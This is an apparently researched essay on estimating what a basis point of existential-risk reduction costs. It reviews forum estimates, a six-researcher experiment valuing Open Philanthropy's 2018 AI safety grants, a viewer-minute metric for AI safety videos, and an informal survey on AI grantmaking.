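His answer to Zhang was the $154 million in the second row, because a new grant competes with the last few billion dollars. If he had considered only the loss of all $50 billion, he would have estimated a 7-percentage-point change in risk, or an average of $71 million per basis point. His guesses are as rough as anyone else's, but the method at least separates the marginal price from the average.

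Stein-Perlman's first answer was $50 million, the amount he felt comfortable saying could reduce risk by a basis point. He then considered taking $100 million from existing organisations in exchange for the same reduction, and decided he would refuse. He was indifferent at about $25 million of well-directed money, or $50 million of money as funders actually spend it. He suspected that other people's answers were too high because they had considered only what they could safely promise to achieve. Zhang shared some of his reluctance to take money from existing organisations, and felt much better about taking it from Open Philanthropy's reserves, though a dollar is worth the same in both places.

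Kiely described his method as wrong before he used it. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, had said he expected grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports work on AI risk, to be 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as grants from a sister fund for global health. Kiely assumed that the health fund saved a life for $4,250. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point would save 800,000 present lives in expectation, and saving that many would cost the health fund $3.4 billion. Dividing by 10 and by 100 gives $340 million and $34 million per basis point. The calculation uses no information about AI or any other risk apart from Todd's expectation. Kiely added that the true price per basis point would be higher if Todd's estimate partly reflected the value of preserving future generations.

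Khorton multiplied 7 billion people by 0.01% and by $5,000 a life, which gives $3.5 billion. That figure could be too low if losing everyone is much more than twice as bad as losing half of humanity. It could be too high for projects that help survivors rebuild, since most people alive today would still die.

NunoSempere extended the sum to future years. If N people are alive at any time, each is worth $X, and value shrinks at a rate d each year, the whole future is worth N × X ÷ d. With 7 billion people, $5,000 each and a rate of 5%, one basis point of that total is $70 billion. With 10 billion people, $10,000 each and a rate of 0.01%, it is $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. A commenter objected that a constant population was unrealistic and that the answer changes greatly with the discount rate.

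The formula also wrongly counts $X for every person in every year, whereas $5,000 is the cost of saving a whole life. Spreading $5,000 over 40 years gives $125 a year, which reduces the $70 billion to $1.75 billion. That is less than Khorton's figure because discounting at 5% makes an endless future worth only 20 undiscounted years.

### The "last dollar"

Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated a price of $200 trillion per world saved, which Zhang divided by 10,000 to get $20 billion. He was confused that this figure was so far from his own. 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, an interview from early 2021, explains the purpose of Cotra's estimate. If returns diminish, the last dollar a foundation gives away does the least good. The foundation should therefore now fund everything that does more good per dollar than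 its last dollar would, and save the rest of its money.

Finding the value of that dollar requires a funding opportunity that could absorb almost any amount of money. In global health, Open Philanthropy could use GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people. There are so many of them that returns hardly fall as spending grows. Cotra wanted an equivalent for longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future deserve priority. She chose speeding up vaccines and antivirals for new pathogens, because biotechnology is expensive and has many researchers to hire. She doubted that AI safety could absorb the money because the field was so small.

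Her model assumed that humanity would develop these rapid responses eventually, and that funding would bring them forward by several months or a year. The benefit is the portion of pandemic risk they would remove during the time gained. Suppose, for illustration, that engineered pandemics carry a 3% existential risk over a century, or about three basis points a year. If the responses arrived a year earlier and removed a third of that year's risk, they would avert one basis point. At Cotra's rate, the foundation would pay $20 billion for that.

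The $20 billion was the cost of a dependable fallback. Cotra expected to do better, and AI work in particular looked more cost-effective to her colleagues. The fallback costs $25,000 for each life saved among people alive today, about five times what a malaria charity needs to save a life, so it is more cost-effective than global health only for a donor who gives weight to future people.

### Three prices for the same basis point

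Years later, when reviewing these answers, NunoSempere separated three questions that respondents had conflated: how much good a basis point does, what a donor should pay for it to match global health giving, and what the cheapest available basis point costs. An example shows how much the answers differ. Suppose 8 billion people are alive with 40 years left each, and a donor has $5 billion. The first $2 billion of projects costs $50 million per basis point, the next $8 billion costs $200 million per basis point, and a further $40 billion costs $1 billion per basis point.

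| Question | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| How much good does it do? | 32 million life-years at $50,000 to $100,000 | $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion |
| What would match health giving? | 800,000 lives at $5,000 | $4 billion |
| What does the cheapest available one cost? | The dearest project the donor needs to fund | $200 million |

The life-year values in the top row are NunoSempere's. Governments use a similar idea, the value of a statistical life, to evaluate safety rules.

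The donor should use the $4 billion figure to choose between malaria and existential risk, and the $200 million figure to choose among the projects. Every project on the list passes the $4 billion bar, so a donor who applied it to proposals as they arrived might spend everything on the most expensive ones and remove 5 basis points of risk, rather than the 55 that funding the cheapest first would remove.

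The prices also depend on different facts. If saving a life from malaria came to cost $10,000, the matching price would double and the donor's bar for projects would stay at $200 million. If the donor's budget grew to $20 billion, the bar would rise to $1 billion and the other two prices wouldn't change. Zhang had argued that people who value the world at $200 trillion should keep buying risk reduction until a basis point costs $20 billion. A commenter objected on the same grounds, replying that the movement had perhaps $50 billion and that counting the value of an entire galaxy wouldn't change how much it could spend.

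Sorting the answers this way removes most of the disagreement. Answers in the whole table range from $25 million to $100 trillion, a factor of four million. The four people who were thinking mainly about what funders could buy (Stein-Perlman, Zhang, Skade and Habryka) gave answers between $25 million and $1 billion, a factor of 40. Khorton's number is a matching price, and most of NunoSempere's range comes from how much the future is worth.

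Respondents also had to decide what "0.01%" referred to. Zhang meant 0.01 percentage points, not 0.01% of the existing risk. The price also depends on the period. NunoSempere's answer was at least $99 billion for a single cut of 0.01 percentage points over a century, and at least $16 trillion for a cut of that size in every year's risk.

The number of percentage points a project takes off total risk depends on what else might go wrong. A commenter on Zhang's later funding proposal imagined a project that eliminates a 1% risk. If that is the only danger, the project lowers total risk by 100 basis points. If other, independent dangers have a 99% chance of destroying the world, it lowers total risk only from 99.01% to 99%, which is one basis point. The commenter preferred to measure the relative increase in the chance of survival, because it is about 1% in both cases. Zhang found the argument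 reasonable but kept basis points because they were simpler and easier to compare with other funders' figures. A donor who is very pessimistic about AI will therefore estimate that a pandemic project removes fewer basis points of risk than an optimist will, even if they agree about pandemics.

### How a rough guess spread

Zhang's *.01% Fund* (2022) proposed a new funder based on his price. It would give $30,000 to $10 million in seed money to projects that, if all went well, could remove at least a basis point at $100 million to $1 billion each. The fund was mainly for fields other than AI safety, because Zhang thought people understood too little about what would help in AI safety for such a target to be useful. When a commenter asked what existing projects achieved, he said he had no model for any of them. He doubted that anyone could say confidently whether past work on AI safety had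 raised or lowered the risk.

In September 2022 he added a warning to both the question and the proposal. He called the numbers "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust" and worried that further writing and large decisions based on them would produce an information cascade, in which people adopt a figure because others seem to accept it, and each adoption looks like fresh support. He had come to think there were more reasons for the cost of a basis point to be higher than lower. But he also thought overspending did more harm than underspending, which was a reason to keep the bar strict.

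By then other people were already using the range. A month earlier Eli Lifland, a forecaster, had used the number of people alive to convert it to a cost per life of $125 to $1,250, which he put in a table beside $4,500 for global health. A reader objected that the range was a proposed bar, not an estimate of what anyone had achieved, and that proposing GiveWell fund charities that save a life for $500 wouldn't mean such charities exist. Zhang replied that much of his gut feeling came from an afternoon of fairly clear thinking, followed by a few days of worse thinking and conversation. Lifland had labelled his figures as rough, and agreed that the label probably wasn't enough.

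In the comments on Neel Nanda's *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, one person supposed that a 0.1-percentage-point reduction would cost $100 billion. Another put it below $10 billion, or $1 billion per basis point, and cited Zhang, who had "only thought about this for a few hours" but was well informed. The second commenter said their own estimates agreed, but it's unclear how much Zhang's figure had influenced them. A third expected the next $10 billion to remove about a full percentage point, or $100 million per basis point, and later billions to remove far less.

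According to NunoSempere, Thomas Kwa, another member of the movement, wrote a private document estimating the price of "everything in EA", and derived those prices by working back from Zhang's answer. Kwa's list therefore agrees with Zhang's range, but the agreement isn't independent evidence that either is right.

SoGive wanted a threshold for recommending charities. It first applied its usual £5,000 per life, which gave £4 billion per basis point for people alive today. For the largest future it considered, the result was £2.5 × 10⁵⁵, more than forty orders of magnitude above all the money in the world. It then tabulated the forum answers and tentatively adopted their median of about $1 billion, or £750 million. SoGive quoted Zhang's warning in full and recommended a proper survey of funders, charities and experts.

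It also said that the forum figures in its table were all below £4 billion, although the table included NunoSempere's much larger ones, and suggested that respondents might have marked their estimates down for uncertainty. The difference between a matching price and a buying price explains the low answers better, since Skade and Stein-Perlman weren't valuing lives.

*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (Grilo, 2024) uses the median of a similar collection of answers, about $460 million per basis point, in a further calculation. Its main argument is about how much a basis point is worth. Preventing extinction makes worlds with almost no value less likely, but the probability may shift to worlds only slightly better than those, not to a vast and flourishing future.

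Zhang's estimate had some independent support. A friend had divided the movement's funds by the remaining risk, adjusted for the difference between average and marginal grants, and got slightly lower numbers. A Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker other than Habryka had also given Zhang similar numbers. But people who answered in the public thread could read Zhang's answer first, and Stein-Perlman explicitly compared his own with it. So a median that counts each reply as a separate judgement probably overstates the amount of evidence.

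### Thresholds from first principles

NunoSempere derived his own thresholds for SoGive without polling anybody. They are the floor of about $5.4 million and the ceiling of about $3 billion per basis point described earlier, with a price for technical safety research in between.

To get the floor, he divided the funders' money by the total risk. With $9 billion and a risk of 18%, or 1,800 basis points, for example, the floor would be $5 million per basis point. He assumed that Open Philanthropy had about $10 billion, not all of it meant for existential risk, and allowed for other funders. His interval for the floor is $1.5 million to $13.2 million. Costing more than the floor is no reason to reject a project, since funders may never find enough work that cheap.

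For the ceiling, he estimated the most humanity could conceivably spend. Mid-range values from his estimates are 32 million people working for 16 years at $63,000 a year, which costs about $32 trillion. Dividing by the 10,000 basis points between certain doom and safety gives $3.2 billion per basis point, and his interval runs from $400 million to $23 billion. He recognized that this limit doesn't strictly bind a small donor, who might care more about the future than humanity does, but he kept it because a project that costs more per basis point couldn't solve the problem even with all the world's resources.

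The ceiling depends heavily on the assumption that doom is otherwise certain. If the same effort were needed to remove a 10% risk, it would buy only 1,000 basis points at $32 billion each, and Cotra's $20 billion fallback would fall below the ceiling. The original ceiling is close to Khorton's $3.5 billion only by coincidence, since it comes from wages and Khorton's figure comes from the price of malaria prevention.

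The price for technical research is the most likely to affect a real decision, because NunoSempere would turn down any project that did worse than funding more researchers. SoGive's doubts about the inputs to his range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion could therefore matter a great deal. If 500 researchers were paid $200,000 a year for two years, at a total cost of $200 million, and removed 3 percentage points of risk, the price would be about $670,000 per basis point, an eighth of the floor. These inputs only illustrate the direction SoGive suspected, but they would turn technical research from a middling purchase into one that funders should rush to make.

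Even NunoSempere's own median of $26.7 million is stricter than Zhang's threshold. Zhang would gladly have paid $100 million for a well-supported basis point of risk reduction, but under NunoSempere's rule, that money would go to researchers instead.

His calculation leaves out the possibility that the AI safety community has done harm. He noted that people connected with it helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that its warnings may have drawn less scrupulous developers to a powerful technology. He suggested that donors could favour research with little potential for misuse, accept some chance of a harmful grant, or conclude that AI now gets so much attention that a little more makes no difference.

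He had first hoped to use the Long-Term Future Fund as the benchmark, as GiveWell uses GiveDirectly, but gave up the idea because the fund's returns fall steeply as it grows, its results vary greatly from year to year, and it spends only about an hour on each grant. Copying another funder's bar can also lead to the error Zhang feared, in which two funders each take the other's refusal as a sign of hidden problems and both reject a good project that neither has examined.

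## Six researchers value nine grants by four methods

Someone who can't say what a basis point costs may still feel able to say that one grant did ten times as much good as another. In 2022 NunoSempere tested how well knowledgeable people could make such relative judgements in a couple of hours. For *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, he asked six researchers to value the nine grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce AI risk.

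He chose friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted and who already knew something about the grants. They were Gavin Leech, Misha Yagudin, Ozzie Gooen, Jaime Sevilla, Daniel Filan and one person who stayed anonymous.

| Grant | Amount | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley, AI safety research | $1,145,000 | Gaining influence |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018 class | $1,135,000 | Gaining influence |
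| Ought, general support | $525,000 | Alignment of existing kinds of AI |
| Oxford University, global politics of AI (GovAI) | $429,770 | Governance |
| Wilson Center, AI policy seminars | $400,000 | Gaining influence |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retraining programme | $150,000 | Abstract alignment research |
| AI Impacts, general support | $100,000 | Seeking clarity |
| Stanford University, machine learning security | $100,000 | Alignment of existing kinds of AI |
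| Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, scholarships | Not listed | Abstract alignment research |

### The question

NunoSempere asked participants for the "relative ex-post counterfactual values" of the grants. "Ex-post" means after the fact, so participants judged what the grants had achieved by 2022, not what Open Philanthropy could have expected in 2018. The values were also counterfactual, so a grant to an excellent project could be worth little if another funder would have paid for it instead.

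Participants answered in ranges. The software treated "1 to 10" as a 90% interval on a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Participants left cost out of their estimates because anyone can divide by it later. For example, if the GovAI grant did 30 times as much good as the fellowship, it did about 80 times as much per dollar, since it cost less than half as much.

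NunoSempere later realised he hadn't made clear whether participants should estimate actual or expected value. Suppose a research grant has an 80% chance of being worthless and a 20% chance of being worth 50 units. Its expected value is 10, so a participant thinking about expected value might give a narrow range around 10, while one thinking about actual value should give a range from 0 to 50. He suspected this confusion explained why many of the ranges were so narrow.

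### From pairs to a scale

The first method used an app that shows two items at a time, and the user enters how many times as valuable one is as the other. *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* (2021) introduced the app and proposed that enough such answers would put all the items on one scale, even if some pairs were never compared directly. The app sorts the items as it goes, so a user doesn't have to judge all 36 possible pairs of nine grants, and one participant judged only 20. Sorting also rules out circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

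The sizes of the answers can still clash. The same participant said that:

- the fellowship was worth 100 to 1,000 times as much as the Ought grant
- the GovAI grant was worth 20 to 50 times as much as the fellowship
- the GovAI grant was worth 100 to 1,000 times as much as the Ought grant

Taking the geometric mean of each range's ends as its midpoint gives 316 for the first answer and 32 for the second, which together imply that GovAI is worth about 10,000 times as much as Ought. The participant's direct answer has a midpoint of 316. Even the low ends of the first two ranges multiply to 2,000, which is above the top of the direct answer's range.

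NunoSempere had run into the same problem six months earlier, when he had six researchers compare 15 documents ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), he reported that a chain of Yagudin's comparisons implied one document was 400 times as valuable as another, while Yagudin's direct comparison of the two gave a ratio of 33.

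He solved this by choosing one item as a reference and following every chain of comparisons that runs steadily up or down to it. He then took the geometric mean of the results, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. The two routes from GovAI to Ought give 10,000 and 316, and their geometric mean is about 1,780. An ordinary average would be about 5,200, and the smaller answer would barely affect it. The geometric mean treats overestimates and underestimates by the same factor as equally large errors.

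The rule has an awkward feature, which appears when the same three answers are measured from different reference items:

| Ratio | As stated | Measured from Ought | Measured from GovAI | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship to Ought | 316 | 316 | 56 | 100 |
| GovAI to fellowship | 32 | 5.6 | 32 | 10 |
| GovAI to Ought | 316 | 1,780 | 1,780 | 1,000 |

GovAI was worth either 6 or 32 times as much as the fellowship, depending on the choice of reference, which should not matter. The last column uses a method from *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022) that avoids this problem. Moss took logarithms, so that each stated ratio became a difference between two values plus an error, and then used linear regression to find the values that minimized the squared errors. Here the regression divides the inconsistency equally among the three answers, changing each by a factor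 of about 3.2.

When Moss applied the regression to the 15 documents, the six researchers' values agreed fairly well, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The sizes of those values were much less certain. The 95% interval for Shannon's paper, based on Leech's answers, ran from 135 to 150,000 times the value of the reference document. Moss advised participants not to try to be consistent, because people who remember their earlier answers and calculate the next one from them stop supplying new information.

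Neither method works if a grant might have done harm. Suppose two routes value a grant at +4 and −9 units. Their product is −36, which has no real square root. If the routes give −4 and −9, the square root of the product is +6, so two estimates of harm combine into an estimate of benefit. Negative numbers have no real logarithms either. NunoSempere hadn't planned for negative values, and they ruined some of his combined estimates. He later described a slower alternative, mixing the distributions by drawing at random from each. With +4 and −9 in equal shares, the mixture has a mean of −2.5.

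People may also exaggerate when asked how many times more valuable one thing is than another. Deep Funding, a project to divide money among the software projects that the Ethereum cryptocurrency network relies on, collected about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, the median answer was that one project was worth 5 times as much as the other, but the values that best fitted all the answers implied a median ratio of 1.8. Some of that gap comes from combining the answers of jurors who disagreed about which project was better, as they did 40% of the time. But if exaggeration explains part of the gap, long chains of comparisons will compound it, because the exaggerated ratios are multiplied together.

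*deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) found that jurors agreed more often about which project was more valuable when the choices were more varied. Two jurors chose the same project 63% of the time among Ethereum's core software and 89% of the time on a more varied list, though these figures rest on only 60 and 28 pairs. The analysis found little sign that thinking for longer led to better judgements, but it had no correct answers to check them against.

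### A tree, a best guess and a hundred points

For the second method, participants filled in a tree of comparisons. They compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, so they measured both the fellowship and the Wilson Center seminars against the Berkeley grant. They then compared each of the five kinds of work with one year's work by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. Some also estimated how much that year of work reduces existential risk, which converts the whole tree into absolute units. One estimated a reduction of 0.03 percentage points.

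The tree needs only nine comparisons for nine grants. Each grant is connected to the top by a single route, so the answers can't contradict one another, which also means they can't reveal a mistake. If a participant overrates the Berkeley grant tenfold, the estimated values of the fellowship and the seminars also rise tenfold.

A later format, *relative value functions*, has the same strength and weakness. Its users write code that calculates the ratio between the values of any two items as a range, which is narrower when the items are similar. A commenter predicted that people would often contradict themselves, for instance by saying that an apple and a banana are each worth five cherries but an apple is worth two bananas. The reply was that code makes it easy to produce consistent tables. It does, but it also removes the contradictions that would have shown that the person was unsure.

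Each participant then saw the results of the first two methods side by side and gave a best guess, which NunoSempere rescaled so that the nine grants added up to 100. About a month later, the group discussed all nine grants in an hour. Finally, each person divided roughly 100 points among the grants. Some found this easier and less painful than the comparisons. The process took each person two to three hours. One participant used only the app before the discussion, and another missed the discussion and read the notes.

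Using points may also have made the answers look more alike. Someone who thinks GovAI was worth 10,000 times as much as Ought can say so in the app. With 100 points to hand out, most people with that view would probably give Ought zero or one, and so would most people who think the ratio is 200.

### What the answers showed

NunoSempere was very surprised to find that participants' own estimates were often inconsistent. He checked whether each person's 90% intervals from the app and the tree overlapped, for five people and nine grants, and in 19 of the 45 cases they didn't. One person's intervals failed to overlap on six grants, and another's on only one.

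If two intervals for the same quantity don't overlap, at least one of them must miss the true value. A well-judged 90% interval misses 10% of the time, so at most 20% of pairs should fail to overlap, but 42% did. A few participants gave 80% intervals, but even if everyone had, the limit would be 40%. Either the ranges were much too narrow or people were estimating different things with the two methods.

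Most participants thought one grant had produced most of the value. Before the discussion, one researcher gave GovAI 71 points and the scholarships 21, leaving 8 for the other seven grants. The group saw several grants as close to worthless and disagreed about whether some had done harm.

After the discussion, the estimates mostly agreed. The six final ranges for GovAI all include the values from 48 to 54. The narrowest was 48 to 90, another went as low as −16, and the widest was 0.1 to 1,000. But wide ranges overlap easily, and the widest would overlap with almost any other estimate. The final figures also contained mistakes. A reader noticed that one participant gave a range of 250 to 320 for the fellowship, although their median was 35.

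### Accuracy or conformity

NunoSempere took the convergence as weak evidence that the estimates were accurate. Participants may have learned relevant facts from one another, or they may have given in to social pressure. Even deference could improve the estimates if the group correctly identified who knew most about each grant. One participant thought the later agreement came from common sense and moving points between grants, not from the comparisons.

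He suggested asking a separate group to value the same grants and checking whether its answers matched. Researchers have made this kind of comparison with panels that review scientific work. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which discussion increased agreement within a panel but didn't increase agreement between two panels discussing the same submission, and often reduced it. This suggests that a panel can agree without finding the right answer.

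The trial tested one possible cause, that reviewers follow whoever speaks first. Its organisers asked either the most positive or the most negative reviewer to open the discussion of each of 1,544 borderline papers at a large machine learning conference. They found no evidence that the choice affected which papers the conference accepted. People could still conform in other ways, such as by settling on a shared idea of what deserves a high score.

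NunoSempere's participants also had similar backgrounds, which can produce agreement by itself. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews of grant applications in Norway and found that reviewers of the same gender disagreed less, though most of the effects it measured were small. Six friends and colleagues of one organiser probably share many more relevant assumptions than two reviewers of the same gender do.

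Discussion can improve accuracy on questions with checkable answers. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of stranded turtles. Participants made private estimates, discussed them in groups, then estimated privately again. The second estimates were more accurate than the first, and the groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates.

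Other results are less encouraging. In *Adolescents show collective intelligence which can be driven by a geometric mean*, 96 of 147 young people had a first estimate that was further from the truth than their group's agreed answer. When they answered again as individuals, only 76 had improved, about what chance would produce. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how a group that starts with a shared bias can come to agree more strongly on a wrong answer.

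Monitoring programmes regularly measure reefs, so the reef experts could also learn where they had been wrong. Grant evaluators lack this feedback, because nobody has ever measured how much a grant reduced existential risk. The final ranges for GovAI are therefore best treated as one group's opinion, and a donor who counts them as six separate confirmations will be far too confident.

### The briefing

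Before the estimates, NunoSempere sent participants a briefing on the nine grants that included some of his own opinions. Some participants complained about this and said they had used the briefing's links to sources but paid little attention to his views, while others found his opinions useful. Every participant received the same briefing, so there is no way to tell how much it changed their answers or how much of their agreement came from it.

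He admitted it might have caused anchoring, but wasn't very worried, because he had written it in good faith and thought anchoring to something accurate did little harm. He compared it to forecasters starting from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Eli Lifland, who commented on a draft, disagreed. He would want forecasters to find their own base rate, and pointed out that an organiser will naturally think his own opinions are accurate.

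NunoSempere proposed a better procedure, in which participants would first read a summary limited as far as possible to facts and make their own estimates. They would then read a separate document with the organiser's opinions and could adjust their estimates. The organiser could also measure how much the opinions mattered by comparing each person's estimates before and after.

### GovAI in absolute terms

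NunoSempere also tried estimating GovAI's effect directly, by following one way it could reduce risk. Allan Dafoe, who had led GovAI, had gone to work on long-term strategy and governance at the AI company DeepMind, where he might influence how it handled a dangerous system. NunoSempere used these numbers:

- a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2030
- a 30% chance that, if so, it happens in Britain
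- a 90% chance that, if so, DeepMind builds it
- a rise from 50% to 55% in the chance that it then goes well, thanks to GovAI

The first three multiply to 3.24%, which is the chance that GovAI's influence matters at all. Multiplying that by 5 percentage points gives 0.162 points, or 16.2 basis points. NunoSempere's answer was half that, 0.081 points. He seems to have also multiplied by the 50% starting chance, though the rise from 50% to 55% already accounts for it.

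He then replaced the single numbers with ranges: 1% to 30%, 10% to 50%, 80% to 100%, and a rise of 0.1 to 10 points. He reported a result of 0.52 points, which he said was about six times his first estimate. But the ranges as written give a mean of about 0.052 points, so he appears to have misplaced the decimal point. Later in the same post, he gives the figure as 0.72.

| Version | Basis points averted | Value at $100 million each |
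|---|---|---|
| Single numbers, as posted | 8.1 | $810 million |
| Single numbers, recalculated | 16.2 | $1.6 billion |
| Ranges, as posted | 52 | $5.2 billion |
| Ranges, recalculated | 5.2 | $520 million |

The corrections reverse his comparison. The ranges now give about a third of the single-number estimate, mainly because he became more pessimistic about the last input, whose midpoint fell from 5 points to 1. His conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity still holds, because in every version GovAI is worth far more than it cost. If it had spent $10 million in total, raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to just 50.03% would make it worth funding at Linch Zhang's stricter price of $100 million per basis point.

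That makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. NunoSempere based the 5-point rise mostly on Dafoe's job, called the method very crude, and could imagine a better estimate falling anywhere from below 0.5 points to above 5. His calculation also gives GovAI full credit for whatever Dafoe achieved at DeepMind, and has no term for the chance that it did harm. Lifland thought the result was too optimistic. He also objected that it left out the main way he expected GovAI to matter, by bringing more people into the field.

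Lifland could make that objection because the steps were written down. A person who only gives GovAI 71 points out of 100 doesn't state their assumptions about Britain, DeepMind or Dafoe. NunoSempere concluded that relative values were best for relatively small decisions and that important decisions deserved a worked-out path to impact. Relative values are more stable, however. If a donor decides that the future is ten times as valuable as they had thought, their absolute estimates change, but the ratios between grants that all work by protecting the future stay the same.

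Relative values also take fairly little time to collect. The experiment took 20 to 40 hours in total, including the organiser's time, and NunoSempere estimated that 0.5 to 2 full-time workers could cover the 300 to 1,000 grants that effective altruist funders made each year. Lifland would have preferred a few thorough evaluations of whole organisations.

### Counting minutes of viewing

Evaluators can avoid both small probabilities and direct comparisons of worth by measuring something halfway along the path. Abramovitch and Austin did this when they rated AI safety video channels in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes. In full, their formula is:

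adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

An audience chosen at random from all humanity scores 1, and more influential viewers score higher. Fidelity measures how well a video gets an important message across, and the average video by Robert Miles, a long-established AI safety YouTuber, scores 1. The message score runs from −1 to 1, where −1 is the opposite of what the evaluator wants people to hear. Suppose 100,000 people each watch a third of a 12-minute video, which scores 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.75 for message. Multiplying the 400,000 minutes of viewing by the three scores gives 600,000 adjusted minutes. If the video cost $4,000, the result is 150 adjusted minutes per dollar, at the low end of what they found for good channels.

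They compared this with other ways of buying attention. Paying people the global average income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting existing videos on YouTube would buy about 8. These comparisons don't depend on anyone's opinion about AI risk, and creators could correct the data. Miles replied that the analysis had overstated his funding about threefold and left out his videos on another channel, and that his score should therefore be more than 12 times as high.

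The choice of unit also affects the ranking. Counting minutes treats a viewer's hundredth minute as worth as much as the first. Michael Dickens doubted this and recalculated the ranking using views per dollar. Michaël Trazzi's short TikTok videos, which had scored far below the good channels, came first with 217 views per dollar, while the next best had 36. Abramovitch defended counting minutes by asking when anyone had last taken action because of a video under a minute long.

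Another commenter pointed out that the analysis ends when someone watches a video, and suggested also measuring changes in viewers' opinions and then in their behaviour. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such risks, replied that in its surveys an average of 22% of people lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing a media item. Measuring opinions is closer to the goal than measuring viewing, but it doesn't show how much a changed mind reduces the risk.

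Austin Chen said he was more confident in the rankings than in the value of one adjusted minute, and wondered whether they should have asked grantmakers what they would pay for one. He and Abramovitch both had an interest in the answer because they were connected with Manifund, which funds such videos and was considering funding more. Mox later advertised a fellowship for 20 video creators by citing about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, which it called remarkable efficiency. In April 2026, Chen told a reader of Trazzi's thread that Manifund had no other analyses of this kind in preparation.

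The definition of the unit makes the missing step easier to picture. At 200 adjusted minutes per dollar, $100 million buys 20 billion adjusted minutes, equivalent to everyone on Earth watching two and a half minutes of an average Robert Miles video with exactly the message the donor wants. If that would reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, the videos cost $100 million per basis point. If the same reduction would take 25 minutes per person, they cost $1 billion per basis point.

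## Surveys of specialists: exchange rates and rating scales

NunoSempere's six participants each spent two or three hours on nine specific grants. A survey can reach many more specialists, and take each of them only a few minutes, if it asks about general categories such as one more researcher or one more journalist. But respondents then have to imagine a typical member of each category, and they may imagine different ones.

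### Pricing everything in researchers

In 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was making AI safety grants and wanted to know how other people valued different parts of the field. In *Open Thread 343* he invited readers who knew about AI alignment, AI policy or grantmaking to take a survey of about 15 minutes. He reported the answers in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024). He dropped 11 of the 61 respondents, mostly for failing a comprehension question at the start, leaving 50.

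Alexander's unit was one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. He avoided dollars because a dollar means different things to people who manage very different sums. A respondent might say that creating one AI journalist was worth creating two such researchers, or half of one. One item on the list was $1 million for a smart grantmaker with good values, which let him convert researchers into dollars. At the median, the $1 million was worth eight researchers, or $125,000 each.

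Commenters worked out several ratios between the median answers. Combined with the $125,000, those ratios give the following prices:

| Good | Worth in researchers | Worth in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| US AI policy better by 5 percentage points | 65 | $8.1 million |
| One big company's approach to safety better by 5 points | 20 | $2.5 million |
| An extraordinary policy person | 15 | $1.9 million |
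| A technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 |
| A good video explainer | 2 | $250,000 |
| An AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
| A typical policy person | 0.7 | $87,500 |

Alexander recommended using the results only as "a very rough starting point". The $125,000 was the middle of a wide range of estimates, and many respondents said they were very unsure or that the questions were ambiguous. Separating policy people from technical people or giving more weight to the respondents he trusted most made little difference.

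The survey's definitions caused some of the trouble. One commenter thought that the best and worst people who fit its description of an exceptional technical researcher could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. The same commenter thought that one of the two policy categories described people far less qualified than the typical technical researcher, and that the other described people far more qualified. Between the two was someone who had worked in government long enough to know how it operates but had no special connections, and the commenter would have valued one such person above ten people in the junior category. Others asked whether "creating" a researcher covered a year's work or a whole career.

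### What a researcher costs

A commenter who helped run MATS pointed out that Alexander's rounded figure of $100,000 was about four to five times the cost of adding one person to a MATS class, which puts that cost at $20,000 to $25,000. A grantmaker with $1 million could therefore pay for 40 to 50 extra places, yet the median respondent thought $1 million was worth only eight researchers.

Several things could explain the gap. Alexander had told respondents to picture a graduate from the middle of the class, and another commenter argued that the extra person admitted to a bigger class will usually be worse. The cost of a place also leaves out earlier preparation. Most participants have already read for dozens or hundreds of hours, or spent time in institutions that somebody else paid for.

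The MATS commenter accepted the first point but thought the effect was small. Mentors choose participants by their own criteria and seldom compete for the same people, so an extra place may let the programme take on another mentor instead of admitting the next name on a single list. The commenter guessed that even with a single list, the extra person might be worth a little under 80% of the middle one, which would lower the ratio to three or four. Respondents may also not have known what a place cost. They were asked what a researcher was worth, and $125,000 is no better an estimate of the price than Zhang's funding bar was.

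### Five points of American policy

The first row drew the most criticism. One commenter, who admitted to being biased, called the results "extremely implausibly bearish on public policy". The commenter argued that the United States can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies and has a budget of $6 trillion, so a 5% improvement in its AI policy ought to be worth far more than $8.1 million, 13 academics or 32.5 video explainers. Someone replied, in partial defence of the results, that the best AI think tanks were asking for grants of $2 million to $5 million and seemed to have influence, so perhaps a good grantmaker could buy the improvement for $8 million.

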